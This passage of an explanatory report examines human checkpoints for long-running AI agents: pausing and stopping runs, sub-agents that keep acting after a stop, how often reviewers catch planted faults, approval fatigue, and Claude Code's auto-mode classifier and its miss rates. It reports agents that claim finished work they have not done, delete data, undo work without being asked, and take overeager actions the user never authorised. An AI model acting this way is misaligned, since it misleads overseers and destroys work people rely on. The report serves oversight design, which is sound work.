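3. **Write the report.** The harness takes the facts from logs and test results, and marks the agent's own account as such. In a set of 1,750 coding runs that Jarmak reports, one of four models submitted work every time, but an outside check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of its runs.

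4. **Wait.** The harness withdraws the agent's permission to change anything and shuts the process down. On Cloudflare's platform, a sleeping agent uses no computing power, and an email or a web request can wake it. The platform therefore suits approvals that take hours or days, though the retailer still bears the cost of the delay.

5. **Resume, change course or wind down.** The engineer decides, and the harness grants only the permissions that the decision needs.

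When a person resumes the run, the harness should give the model its original instructions again and compare the files with the saved record. If a colleague edited one of the programs at seven, an approval based on the six o'clock version may no longer apply. If the person changes course, for example by adding the finance department's seven years of order history, the agent should first list the finished work that the change affects. Winding down ends the run for good, so the harness cancels the agent's passwords and saved schedules. A schedule that survives a restart could otherwise start the agent again after everyone thought it had finished.

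The agent also has to avoid doing the same thing twice. Suppose that on Wednesday it copies the fortieth batch of orders and the machine fails before recording whether the batch went through. The restarted agent may copy the batch a second time, or assume that it succeeded when it didn't. Jarmak recommends saving each intention, with an identifier, before acting on it. The restarted agent then finds the unfinished entry and sends batch 40 again under the same identifier. If the batch had already gone through, the database recognises the identifier and returns the earlier result instead of adding duplicate orders. If the database can't recognise identifiers, a person or a program has to compare the original orders with the copies before the agent continues.

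An emergency needs a cruder stop, because a report would not have helped Yue while her mail was disappearing. An engineer should be able to make the harness block the very next command and leave cleanup for later. They should be able to do this from a phone.

### If nobody answers

The engineer who should review Tuesday's work may be ill, asleep or busy. The retailer can let the agent proceed after a set time, or have it abort, which means ending the run and returning to a fallback the engineers chose in advance. The table shows what each default would do if nobody answered for an hour.

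| The agent is waiting for permission to | If it proceeds | If it aborts |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite ten more programs in a private copy | Someone may have to throw the work away in the morning | The retailer loses a night's work |
| Switch the website to the new database | Customers find any fault first, with no engineer watching | The website stays on the old database and the launch slips |
| Finish a switch that has stalled halfway | Service may recover, or bad data may spread | The website goes back to the old database, if the engineers have prepared a way back |
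| Delete the old database | The retailer may lose records for good | The retailer pays to keep the old database a little longer |

The choice comes down to a comparison of expected costs. If q is the chance that the pending action is wrong, L the loss in that case and D the cost of not acting, proceeding is cheaper when

qL < D

The deletion's expected loss of $1,000, worked out earlier, is far more than a few days of storage would cost. Continuing with ten more programs in a private copy carries a 10% chance of wasting $200 of work, an expected loss of $20, which is less than the value of a night's progress.

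Letting an action proceed when nobody answers avoids the hourly cost of a stalled run, and an organisation can reserve it for cases like the private copy. But it removes review when reviewers are busiest. Suppose an engineer catches half of the bad actions among the requests they read, but leaves three requests in ten unanswered. If unanswered requests go through, the gate stops only 35% of bad actions, though the log may record the rest as having passed a human checkpoint. If unanswered requests are aborted, none of those three in ten can do harm by going ahead.

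Engineers who keep finding aborted runs will be tempted to grant broader permission in advance, or to approve requests from their phones without reading them. To reduce the number of aborted runs, the harness can send a request to a deputy if the first engineer doesn't answer within 20 minutes, and abort only if the deputy doesn't answer either.

Some work has no safe default. Goldman quotes Avinash Vootkuri, a data scientist at a large retailer, on agents that investigate security alerts, where a wrong decision either blocks legitimate customers or lets an attacker into the network. Waiting for an answer may also let the attacker in. An organisation running such an agent needs someone on duty at all hours, or has to choose the error it can more easily reverse, such as a block that lapses after half an hour.

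For the migration, the retailer should abort by default and keep a short list of exceptions that an engineer could reverse the next morning.

### What may go on during a stop

An agent that waits fifteen hours for an answer could often do useful work in the meantime, such as running the overnight tests in the migration schedule. But it should not start on programs that rely on the change under review. If the engineer rejects that change, all the work that depends on it is lost too, and a reviewer who knows this may become reluctant to reject anything.

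Someone other than the agent should decide what counts as harmless, because the agent's own judgement would be only as reliable as an instruction. Bret Greenstein of the consulting firm West Monroe told Goldman that scanning messages or tracking news was reasonable overnight work for an agent, but that he wasn't sure he would let one answer customers' feedback while he slept. His distinction is roughly between reading and writing, and a harness can enforce it by giving the agent only read access and a private copy.

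Sub-agents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of its work, should inherit the stop. Otherwise the migration agent could pause while its testing agent went on changing files. Passing a message down the chain isn't enough, because a helper may be in the middle of a long command or may never receive the message. Jarmak describes a safeguard against workers that keep acting after their authority is revoked. Each grant of authority has a number, which the protected system checks with every change. When the engineer stops the run, the harness raises the number from 7 to 8. If the testing agent then sends a change with a 7, the database rejects it. A change with an 8 still has to pass the ordinary checks.

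A helper halfway through a delicate operation should get the same short time as the main agent to reach a safe state. A helper's permissions should end no later than its parent's.

If an agent responds to a halt by trying to undo its mistakes, it takes more actions just when someone has lost confidence in its actions. Undoing work can also destroy the evidence of what happened. Suppose the engineer halts the migration an hour after the website has switched to the new database. If the agent restored the old database on its own initiative, the website would lose an hour of customers' orders. An agent can also be wrong about what can be reversed, as the agent in Lemkin's case was about its deletion.

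The case for undoing the agent's work is strongest when leaving it half-finished does damage, for instance if half the website's pages write to one database and half to the other. The engineers can prepare for this by approving and testing a rollback before the run. "Stop" and "roll back" should then be separate commands, so that a person chooses between them. The agent's passwords should also not give it access to the backup. Jarmak warns that a recovery procedure can pass its tests while depending on credentials whose compromise would also destroy the recovery path.

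### Testing the stop

Engineers should test a stop by trying to get an action past it. They can do this in a full copy of the system, including its database, so that no real data is at risk.

Engineers should first test a refusal. For example, the agent asks to delete an old database, the reviewer says no, and the engineers check whether the database is still there an hour later and again the next day. The refusal has to block every route to the deletion, including the agent's other tools, its sub-agents, scheduled jobs and accounts with broader rights. The engineers should list these routes by checking which people and programs have permission to delete the database, instead of asking the agent which ones it would use. Withdrawing that permission at the database blocks most of the routes at once.

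Next, the engineers make a small change to a command after the reviewer has approved it, for example by replacing the name of the test database with that of the live one. The harness should refuse to run the new version until someone approves it. To detect the change, it can store a fingerprint of the exact command approved, its target and the version of the files, then compare that with what is about to run. Jarmak applies a similar rule to automatic checks, where corrected work gets a new identity and needs a new verdict. The rule can become tiresome if every corrected spelling mistake sends the whole plan back for approval. The engineers can limit the fingerprint to the parts that affect what happens, but then they have to test that limit too.

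The stop must also hold for a run as long as the real one. Yue's weeks of success with a small inbox didn't test what would happen with one large enough to force a summary. The retailer should rehearse with all its programs and a realistic volume of records, and let the harness compact the agent's context at least as often as it would over three days. A quicker test can force the summaries by filling the context with old logs, but it won't catch a password that expires on the second night or a timer that a restart wipes out. Jarmak also suggests killing the process at five points, from before an action begins to after the system records that it finished, and checking each time that the restarted agent doesn't repeat the action.

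Two more tests need only a clock. In the first, the engineers leave a request from the agent unanswered and check whether it aborts when it should. In the second, someone orders an emergency stop from a phone, and the engineers measure how long the agent keeps acting. If the stop takes two minutes, an agent that runs a command every five seconds will run 24 more commands.

These tests should all be judged by what happened to the data. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test that gives an agent isolated tools and grades the records and side effects it leaves, not what it writes. ThinkingBox also measures whether the agent can succeed twenty times in a row. An agent that obeys a stop 95% of the time has a 36% chance of obeying twenty in a row.

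Twenty clean runs are still weak evidence about rare failures. The arithmetic is the same as for errors that multiply over independent steps. To rule out a failure rate of f or more per run with 95% confidence, the engineers need

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

runs without a failure. Twenty clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 14%, and ruling out 1% takes 299. The retailer can't rehearse a three-day migration 299 times. It can send 299 forbidden commands to the harness in an afternoon, because a software lock can be tested apart from the model. It can't do the same for an instruction or a trained habit, whose reliability may depend on everything that came before in the run. This is a practical reason to put the stops that matter most in the harness and the permissions.

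### Microsoft's planned evaluations

Microsoft AI is preparing Humanist AI Evaluations, a set of tests for its own models. Infocom reports that the first version covers 15 basic behaviours, from transparency to support for people's autonomy. Microsoft AI divides each behaviour into smaller attributes and scores a model's response on them. In one scenario, a user seeks an emotional bond and the model must be clear that it is artificial. In another, the model must decline to make or carry out a high-stakes personal decision for the user. In the scenario closest to a human checkpoint, the model must stop a file transfer midway without reversing the finished part on its own.

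That scenario tests whether a model confuses stopping with undoing, which it could easily do. Microsoft AI can also run such scenarios thousands of times at little cost and compare successive versions of a model. The company acknowledges that many of the 15 behaviours can conflict. A halted transfer, for example, leaves the user with only half the files they wanted.

But the published examples are synthetic conversations that Microsoft AI generated with its own model, MAI-Thinking-1. A model can answer correctly in a conversation about a file transfer without any files moving, so its answer doesn't show whether a harness would deliver the stop order in time or whether a sub-agent would keep copying. In a short conversation, the model has also read the order recently, whereas Yue's agent had worked through a large inbox before it lost her instruction.

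Other Microsoft researchers have found failures that a short test would miss. Philippe Laban, Tobias Schnabel and Jennifer Neville had 19 models edit documents over long workflows in 52 professional fields, as IT Pro's *‘LLMs are unreliable delegates’* reports. The strongest models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, corrupted about a quarter of the content on average. They often worked almost perfectly for a while and then lost a great deal at once, rather than adding a small error at every step, and the stronger models mainly failed later. The researchers concluded that benchmarks need longer interactions. Their study concerns document editing rather than obedience to a stop, and developers have since released stronger models, so its percentages don't carry over. Late, sudden failures are still a good reason to distrust a stop that has passed only short tests.

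Microsoft AI expects the evaluations to develop along with the Code and plans to improve them with outside partners, paying attention to how models perform in real use. It could turn the file-transfer scenario into a long-run test by having an agent move 10,000 real files over several hours, with a few compactions, and ordering it to stop at a random moment. The grader would then count the files the agent moved after the order and check that the earlier ones were still where the agent had put them.

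## Making sure the human review catches something

Tests can confirm that the retailer's agent waits for an engineer, but they don't show whether the engineer will notice a fault. A review that misses a fault takes as long as one that finds it, and may leave people trusting the work more than they should. Workplace records show how often people look at an agent's work and how often they step in. Measuring how many faults people miss requires experiments in which the researchers already know where the faults are.

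### What people do as they gain experience

By default, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve each action by hand, but they can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn is about 45 seconds long, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat.

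Anthropic's preferred explanation is that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. They may also have turned the prompts off because they were tired of them. The interruptions support Anthropic's explanation, because people who had stopped paying attention should interrupt less. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical context.

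However, the two increases could come from different people, with some users turning off approvals and no longer watching while others watch more closely. Under automatic approval, a user who would once have refused an action at a prompt has to interrupt instead, so interruptions can rise even if people notice no more problems than before. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that software is unusually easy to test and review.

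Anthropic's post doesn't report how many errors users missed, so we can't tell from its data which reading is right. Even the favourable reading supports replacing step-by-step approval with supervision only while somebody is watching. That condition holds on Tuesday afternoon, when the retailer's engineer is at a desk, but not at three in the morning.

### When the work outgrows the reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that tried to increase its output with AI. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling output per engineer, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before the author merges it. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

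Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average active developer was writing 2.09 times as many pull requests by the last month as in early 2025. The company's total grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of human reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share approved without comment stayed at about half. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to about 84%.

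Reviewers were doing more work than before but still falling behind. By a rough estimate from these figures, the number of pull requests that received a written comment rose by about two-thirds, while about nine times as many as before went without human review.

The company's usual quality measures barely reflected this. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also found that authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two. Reviewers did examine AI-written changes, which drew about 9% more human comments than comparable work by the same authors and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge.

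But these measures are weak evidence of how many faults the reviewers caught. A high merge rate could mean that the code was good or that reviewers had become lenient. A revert happens only after someone notices a fault and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. If the retailer's developers merged a change that lost one refund in a thousand, the revert rate would stay the same until a customer complained. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain.

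Open-source projects show a less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. Pull requests with traces of AI use were typically 8.1 percentage points less likely to have been formally reviewed by someone other than their author. The gap disappeared after the researchers reweighted the contributors, so it may depend more on who submits the work than on AI itself. In the projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) covers, most pull requests that people made with AI closed without any explicit review.

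### How many faults people find

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on requests that look harmless by themselves. In one, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies individual invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

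Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a log in time order | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
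| The same facts, organised around the action's combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

People shown the plain description caught fewer than half of the unsafe requests. Most of the improvement came from showing them more evidence. Organising the same evidence better may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of about 8 points was uncertain, and the true effect could be zero. Reviewers also refused slightly more legitimate requests as the displays became more detailed. The volunteers were not professionals, and real reviewers rarely face a queue where half the requests are unsafe.

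Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked technology workers to check web research that an agent had already finished. In the last of three small studies, 12 people each judged four answers with the original display and four with a redesign that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 77% with the redesign and 73% with the original, a difference too small to mean much in a study this size. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the redesign (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than with the original (3.6).

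Experts miss errors too. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a system in which three AI agents rate teaching videos. When the researchers planted errors in the ratings, experts caught 44% of them and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments run by a team of agents and a person, in which the person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. These shares are not directly comparable with the planted-error results, because agents often corrected an error before the person needed to. The agents tended to diagnose problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical and scientific sense.

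These studies differ too much to average, but they show that a retailer shouldn't assume a competent, willing engineer will catch nearly everything. In the experiments with known faults, people missed from about a quarter to more than half of them, even though they knew their task was to check.

### What human input adds

People can also help by supplying information the agent lacks. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft Research agent that lets its user edit the plan, take over the web browser and approve risky actions. The researchers tested it on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose AI assistants. The agent answered 30.3% of them correctly alone and 51.9% with a user who had notes on how to solve each one, although it asked for help on only 10% of the questions.

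That user, however, was another AI model, as was the user in a second test, where a stronger model without the notes raised the success rate to 42.6%. When the agent gave no final answer, the simulated user supplied one. This happened in 18% of tasks in the test with notes, so those answers could account for much of the improvement.

The result supports asking people for facts that the agent can't find, such as how many years of order history the finance department needs. It isn't evidence of whether a person would spot an error. The researchers describe their tests as a lower bound on the value of human help, because real people can step in at any time. But a simulated user is always available and doesn't get tired, while real people can be away from their desks or give a wrong answer, so the value could also be lower than the tests suggest.

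### Fatigue and deference

Approval fatigue develops as harmless requests pile up, because each one gives the reviewer more reason to expect the next to be harmless. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people got used to consent boxes and browser warnings and accepted them out of habit. If 98 requests in 100 are sound, an engineer who approves all of them unread is right 98% of the time and saves hours of work, so the habit is easy to understand.

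Deference to automation, or automation bias, can affect even the first request of the day. The reviewer reads the evidence but gives too much weight to the machine's conclusion. In the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One participant noticed that an agent was not getting an aquarium's prices from its official website, which defeated the purpose, but trusted it anyway. Another read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed the log, although the browser showed two.

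Fatigue and deference to the agent need different treatment. Sending fewer review requests gives a tired engineer more time for each one, but an engineer who defers to the agent may use that time to read its explanation more carefully and become more convinced by it.

Ben Green's 2022 review found that people generally couldn't do what government oversight policies expected of them. He also warned that such policies can make a faulty system seem acceptable and shift the blame for its mistakes onto its human reviewer. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

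Later work gives somewhat more reason for hope. Sterz and colleagues describe conditions under which oversight could be effective, and the experiment with four displays suggests that reviewers do much better when they see the right evidence. Neither refutes Green, since even with the best display, reviewers let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests. His demand for evidence also applies to the retailer, which has so far only assumed that its engineers will find what they are looking for.

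### Helping reviewers find more

The retailer can begin by dropping requests that don't need a person's attention. Half of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI thought it didn't need permission to add an item to a shopping cart, whereas several wanted it to ask before paying. Some also thought it was excessive to have to approve a changed plan after requesting the change themselves. These are preferences, and none of the studies above measured whether people catch more faults when they get fewer requests. The argument for fewer requests is based on how fatigue works and on what happened to the overloaded reviewers at He and colleagues' company.

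Reducing the number of decisions usually makes each one larger, and it can make them too large. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies found long records of an agent's actions overwhelming. If the retailer replaced all of Tuesday's reviews with one at six in the evening, the engineer would have to review a whole day's rewriting at once. A better way to reduce the load is to group changes that an engineer can judge together and let software handle changes covered by a clear rule.

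The report at each checkpoint should then show what has changed and what remains uncertain. Hossain and colleagues' best display repeated the user's instruction word for word, gave the exact pending action, stated its combined effect and linked that statement to the recorded events. Before the retailer's agent deletes the old database, the report might read:

- **Instruction:** keep all refund records.
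- **Pending action:** delete the old order database.
- **Effect:** one program wrote to this database yesterday, and the new database has no matching records.
- **Not checked:** programs that run only once a month.

An engineer can act on a single statement much faster than on a list of 4,000 commands, but one statement may not be enough when the harm depends on a chain of earlier steps. People approved 7 out of 30 unsafe requests of that kind with the organised display and 7 out of 30 with the plain log.

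A clear report can also make people too confident. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' redesign, a green tick marked each requirement the agent appeared to have met. The researchers prepared the ticks from the agent's own record, so a requirement the agent falsely claimed to have met also got one. They suggest the ticks may have contributed to people's confidence in wrong answers.

For this reason, the facts in the report should come from a source other than the agent's summary. Hossain and colleagues designed their monitor to record the agent's actions and trace which files each new file came from, without using the agent's explanation. The retailer can get similar evidence from the old database's connection logs. No experiment here isolates the benefit of independent evidence, and such evidence can have gaps. In Hossain and colleagues' software tests, the monitor caught 86% of violations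 that depended on earlier steps, but only 64% when part of the record was missing.

Results from the same monitor support giving software more of the work. When it was connected to a gate that blocked suspicious actions, the number of runs in which one agent did something unauthorised fell from 52 out of 120 to 6. The agent completed 100 legitimate tasks instead of 104. No human reviewer took part, but the monitor had a clear rule to enforce in every case. Hossain and colleagues suggest leaving clear cases to the gate and sending people those with missing evidence, which would also reduce the number of requests to reviewers.

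Less evidence supports rotating reviewers. A fresh engineer should be less tired and less attached to earlier decisions, but none of these studies tested rotation. In long projects, a new reviewer also may not know why the team made a particular choice or which programs handle refunds. For the migration, the retailer could rotate reviewers for routine reviews and keep the same knowledgeable people for Monday's list and the final deletion.

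Adding a second reviewer is more expensive. If each catches 60% of faults and their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.4², or 84%. Two engineers who read the same misleading report tend to miss the same faults, so the second should start from different evidence and decide before seeing the first one's verdict.

### Why a low rejection rate proves nothing

Anthropic has reported that Claude Code users approve the large majority of permission prompts. That sounds like rubber-stamping, but it is also what careful users would do if nearly all the requests were sound. The rejection rate R depends on three things:

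R = πc + (1 − π)a

Here π is the share of requests that are faulty, c is the share of faulty requests that the reviewer catches, and a is the share of sound requests that the reviewer rejects. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 20 are faulty, three very different reviewers could each reject about 2% of all requests.

| Reviewer | Faulty requests rejected, out of 20 | Sound requests rejected, out of 980 |
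|---|---|---|
| Finds every fault | 20 | 0 |
| Finds half the faults | 10 | 10 |
| Rejects 20 requests at random | Usually 0 or 1 | About 20 |

A fall in the rejection rate is just as ambiguous, because it could mean that the agent has improved or that the reviewer has stopped reading. A high rate may come from a careful reviewer, a bad agent or a reviewer who rejects anything unfamiliar. The retailer has to know which requests are faulty to tell these apart.

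### Measuring the catch rate with planted faults

The retailer can find out by planting faults itself. Suppose that over several months its engineers carry out 200 reviews, and a colleague secretly puts a fault into 20 of them. The reviewers catch 12, which gives a catch rate of 60%. With so few faults, the estimate is imprecise. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion from a small sample, is

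(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of planted faults and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.6 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 39% to 78%. The reviewers might be catching more than three-quarters of faults or fewer than half. Narrowing the range to about ten points either side would take roughly 90 planted faults, more than one three-day migration can supply, so the retailer would have to combine results from many similar runs.

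The other 180 reviews help estimate how many real faults got through. Suppose the reviewers reject the work in nine of them, and a closer look finds six real faults and three false alarms. If people catch real faults as often as planted ones, those six are 60% of the total, so there were about ten real faults and about four got through. The ends of the interval for the catch rate give a total of roughly 8 to 16, before allowing for chance in the number of real faults found.

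This estimate is accurate only if the planted faults resemble real ones. The *EduPanel* experts caught large errors almost twice as often as small ones, so a test full of obvious mistakes will make reviewers look better than they are. The engineers should copy faults from past incidents and include omissions, for example by removing a known program from the agent's list. Planting one fault in every ten reviews may also make reviewers more alert than usual if real faults are much rarer. Planting fewer would be more realistic, but a useful estimate would take longer.

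To keep the test from causing real harm, the colleague should plant faults only in a copy, and the harness should block any planted action even if the reviewer approves it. Reviewers should know that the retailer runs such tests, but not which requests are part of them. The retailer should also count false alarms, since a reviewer worried about failing could catch every planted fault by rejecting everything. Twenty extra reviews, at 15 minutes and $30 each, would cost $600. Planting the faults in reviews that were already due would cost less.

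Planted faults can also show which kind of report works best. For *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), researchers put 36 errors into an agent-written paper and gave every reviewer the same paper and code. One group could use an AI agent built for auditing, while another had to work without AI tools. The retailer could give two groups of engineers the same faulty migration, provide one group with the agent's summary and the other with the connection logs, and compare their catch rates.

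A low catch rate isn't necessarily the engineers' fault. Jarmak notes that a reviewer can appear ineffective because the interface hid the evidence needed for a judgement. Suppose the 12 catches were 11 of 14 visible errors, such as wrong totals, but only 1 of 6 missing programs. With only six missing programs, the confidence interval for that catch rate is wide, from about 3% to 56%. The result still gives the retailer reason to doubt Monday's review, whose main purpose is to find missing programs. The retailer should change what the engineers see or who reviews the list, then plant another set of omissions to see whether the catch rate rises.

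## Keeping the rule when the market rewards autonomy

Suppose two suppliers bid for the retailer's next migration. One quotes 102 hours because it stops its agent every evening until an engineer has checked the work, and the other quotes 72 because it lets its agent run without stopping. If skipping the reviews adds a 2% chance of losing important records, 49 out of 50 customers who pick the faster supplier will get the same result thirty hours sooner. The retailer can see the delay in the bids but not the accidents that reviews would prevent.

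### What waiting costs

An agent that works for T hours between reviews and waits w hours for each one is working for this share of the time:

T / (T + w)

With the 3.2-hour interval calculated earlier and a 15-minute review, the agent is working 93% of the time. If the reviewer takes 15 hours to answer, that falls to 18%. Most of the loss comes from slow answers, so a supplier can avoid much of it by paying someone to be on call.

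Keeping the rule gets harder as agents speed up. Suppose next year's agent works ten times faster. Work that took 3.2 hours now takes 19 minutes, but the engineer still needs 15 minutes to review it, so the agent works only 56% of the time. The customer gets the migration about six times faster, not ten. Even an infinitely fast agent would deliver it only about 14 times faster. The reviews may find as many faults as before, but each review now holds up far more work.

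Reviews also take a growing share of the total cost as agents get cheaper to run. A $30 review every 3.2 hours costs about $9 an hour. That is about a third of the total if the agent costs $20 an hour to run, and more than four-fifths if it costs $2.

An organisation can also lose its reviews without changing its rule if the people using the agents turn the reviews off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

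### How auto mode replaced the prompts

*Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's launch post for the new setting, says that approving every action by hand kept users from starting a large task and leaving. They could already skip all the checks, but that was dangerous outside an isolated environment. Anthropic meant auto mode as a middle path. In InfoQ's *Inside Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026), Sid Chaudhary, head of product at the software company Intempt, says users can now run Claude "and actually walk away".

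Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes what replaced the prompts. Actions that only read files go through automatically, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can undo. A second AI model, the classifier, judges everything else. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. The classifier makes a quick decision first, then reasons at length about anything it flagged. If it still flags the action, it blocks it, and the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks a person. If it is running without an interface for asking, the harness ends the process.

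The second look exists to reduce interruptions, and it costs some safety.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one that goes further than the user authorised, such as deleting shared files when the user asked for a tidy-up. Anthropic had only 52 real examples, so a 95% confidence interval for the 17% miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. If the retailer's engineer told the agent to "clear out the old order system", the classifier might take that as permission to delete the database.

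At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a long run would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 5,000 actions, even if all of them were harmless. A person would then have to look at the run, but the timing would be unrelated to the state of the work.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It supported the decision with a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts, which is direct evidence of approval fatigue.

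The results also show how little a tired reviewer adds. People caught only six commands that the classifier let through, so requiring both to approve would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake. In the earlier experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who knew they were looking for unsafe requests caught 45% of them from a short description alone. The testers also judged single commands in a stream of routine ones, unlike an engineer who spends two hours reviewing Monday's list. Even in everyday use, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections may be changes of mind, but people seem to give plans more thought.

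Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose the mode, and Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand. If they follow that advice, manual sessions will contain more high-stakes work.

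Auto mode is therefore a good replacement for prompts that people have stopped reading. When Anthropic introduced auto mode's classifier, it wrote that someone who carefully approved every action might be worse off with it. Like OpenAI's monitor, the classifier checks for forbidden actions and doesn't check whether a refunds program is missing.

### Run length as a selling point

Developers advertise how long their agents can keep going. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it said the model had stayed focused for more than 30 hours on complex tasks. Two months later, OpenAI said GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had worked for more than 24 hours in internal tests. In January 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described a group of agents that spent close to a week writing over a million lines of code for a web browser.

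Buyers can learn little from these figures. They come from the sellers, who chose the tasks, and a long run isn't necessarily a successful one. An agent that takes 30 hours may simply be slower than one that takes 10. But the figures are easy to compare, and a product that stopped every evening for a review would look worse on all of them.

Customers value long runs because an agent that stops to ask a question sits idle until someone answers. In *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) calls oversight "the bottleneck" once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. She reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineer Kai Zhou started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and left him three proposed code changes.

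Nuro's overnight agents improve scores on a fixed set of tests, so a bad idea shows up as a lower score. A person also reviews the changes they propose. A mistake usually wastes only a few hours of computing, so this kind of work needs the fewest human checkpoints. The same seven-hour run on customers' records would be much riskier.

AI developers also want this autonomy for their own research. In *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, OpenAI set a target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A laboratory may take longer to build its next model, and everything that builds on it, if its agents wait for approval every evening while a competitor's run all night. A developer therefore has more reason than the retailer to relax the rule for its own agents, although mistakes in AI research may affect far more people than a failed migration.

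### Microsoft's rules and Microsoft's products

Microsoft is a useful test because it publicly favours human control and also sells agents. It relied heavily on OpenAI's models for years, but Gizmodo reports that the two companies have become less close and that Microsoft has begun selling its own MAI models to businesses.

The Humanist AI Code of Conduct covers only the MAI models. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) reports that, under the draft's glossary, the Code doesn't extend to other models just because Microsoft uses or hosts them. Bas Hennis, who writes for a firm that trains organisations in AI governance, gives the example of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant whose models include MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. The Code applies to that model but not to Copilot as a whole, so a customer would have to ask which model is behind each feature. Hennis also reads the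 draft as giving all autonomous work an agreed stopping condition, which would bring it closer to OpenAI's timer than most press accounts suggest.

Other Microsoft rules may apply when the customer chooses another company's model. A July 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct for customers forbids applications that make consequential decisions about people's finances, jobs or legal rights "without appropriate human oversight". An agent that decided whether customers get refunds would probably need such oversight, but it is less clear whether one that moved the refund records would. The code leaves "appropriate" open, so it doesn't set how often a human must check the agent's work. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard now has separate chapters for developers and deployers of AI, with different requirements for models, platforms and applications.

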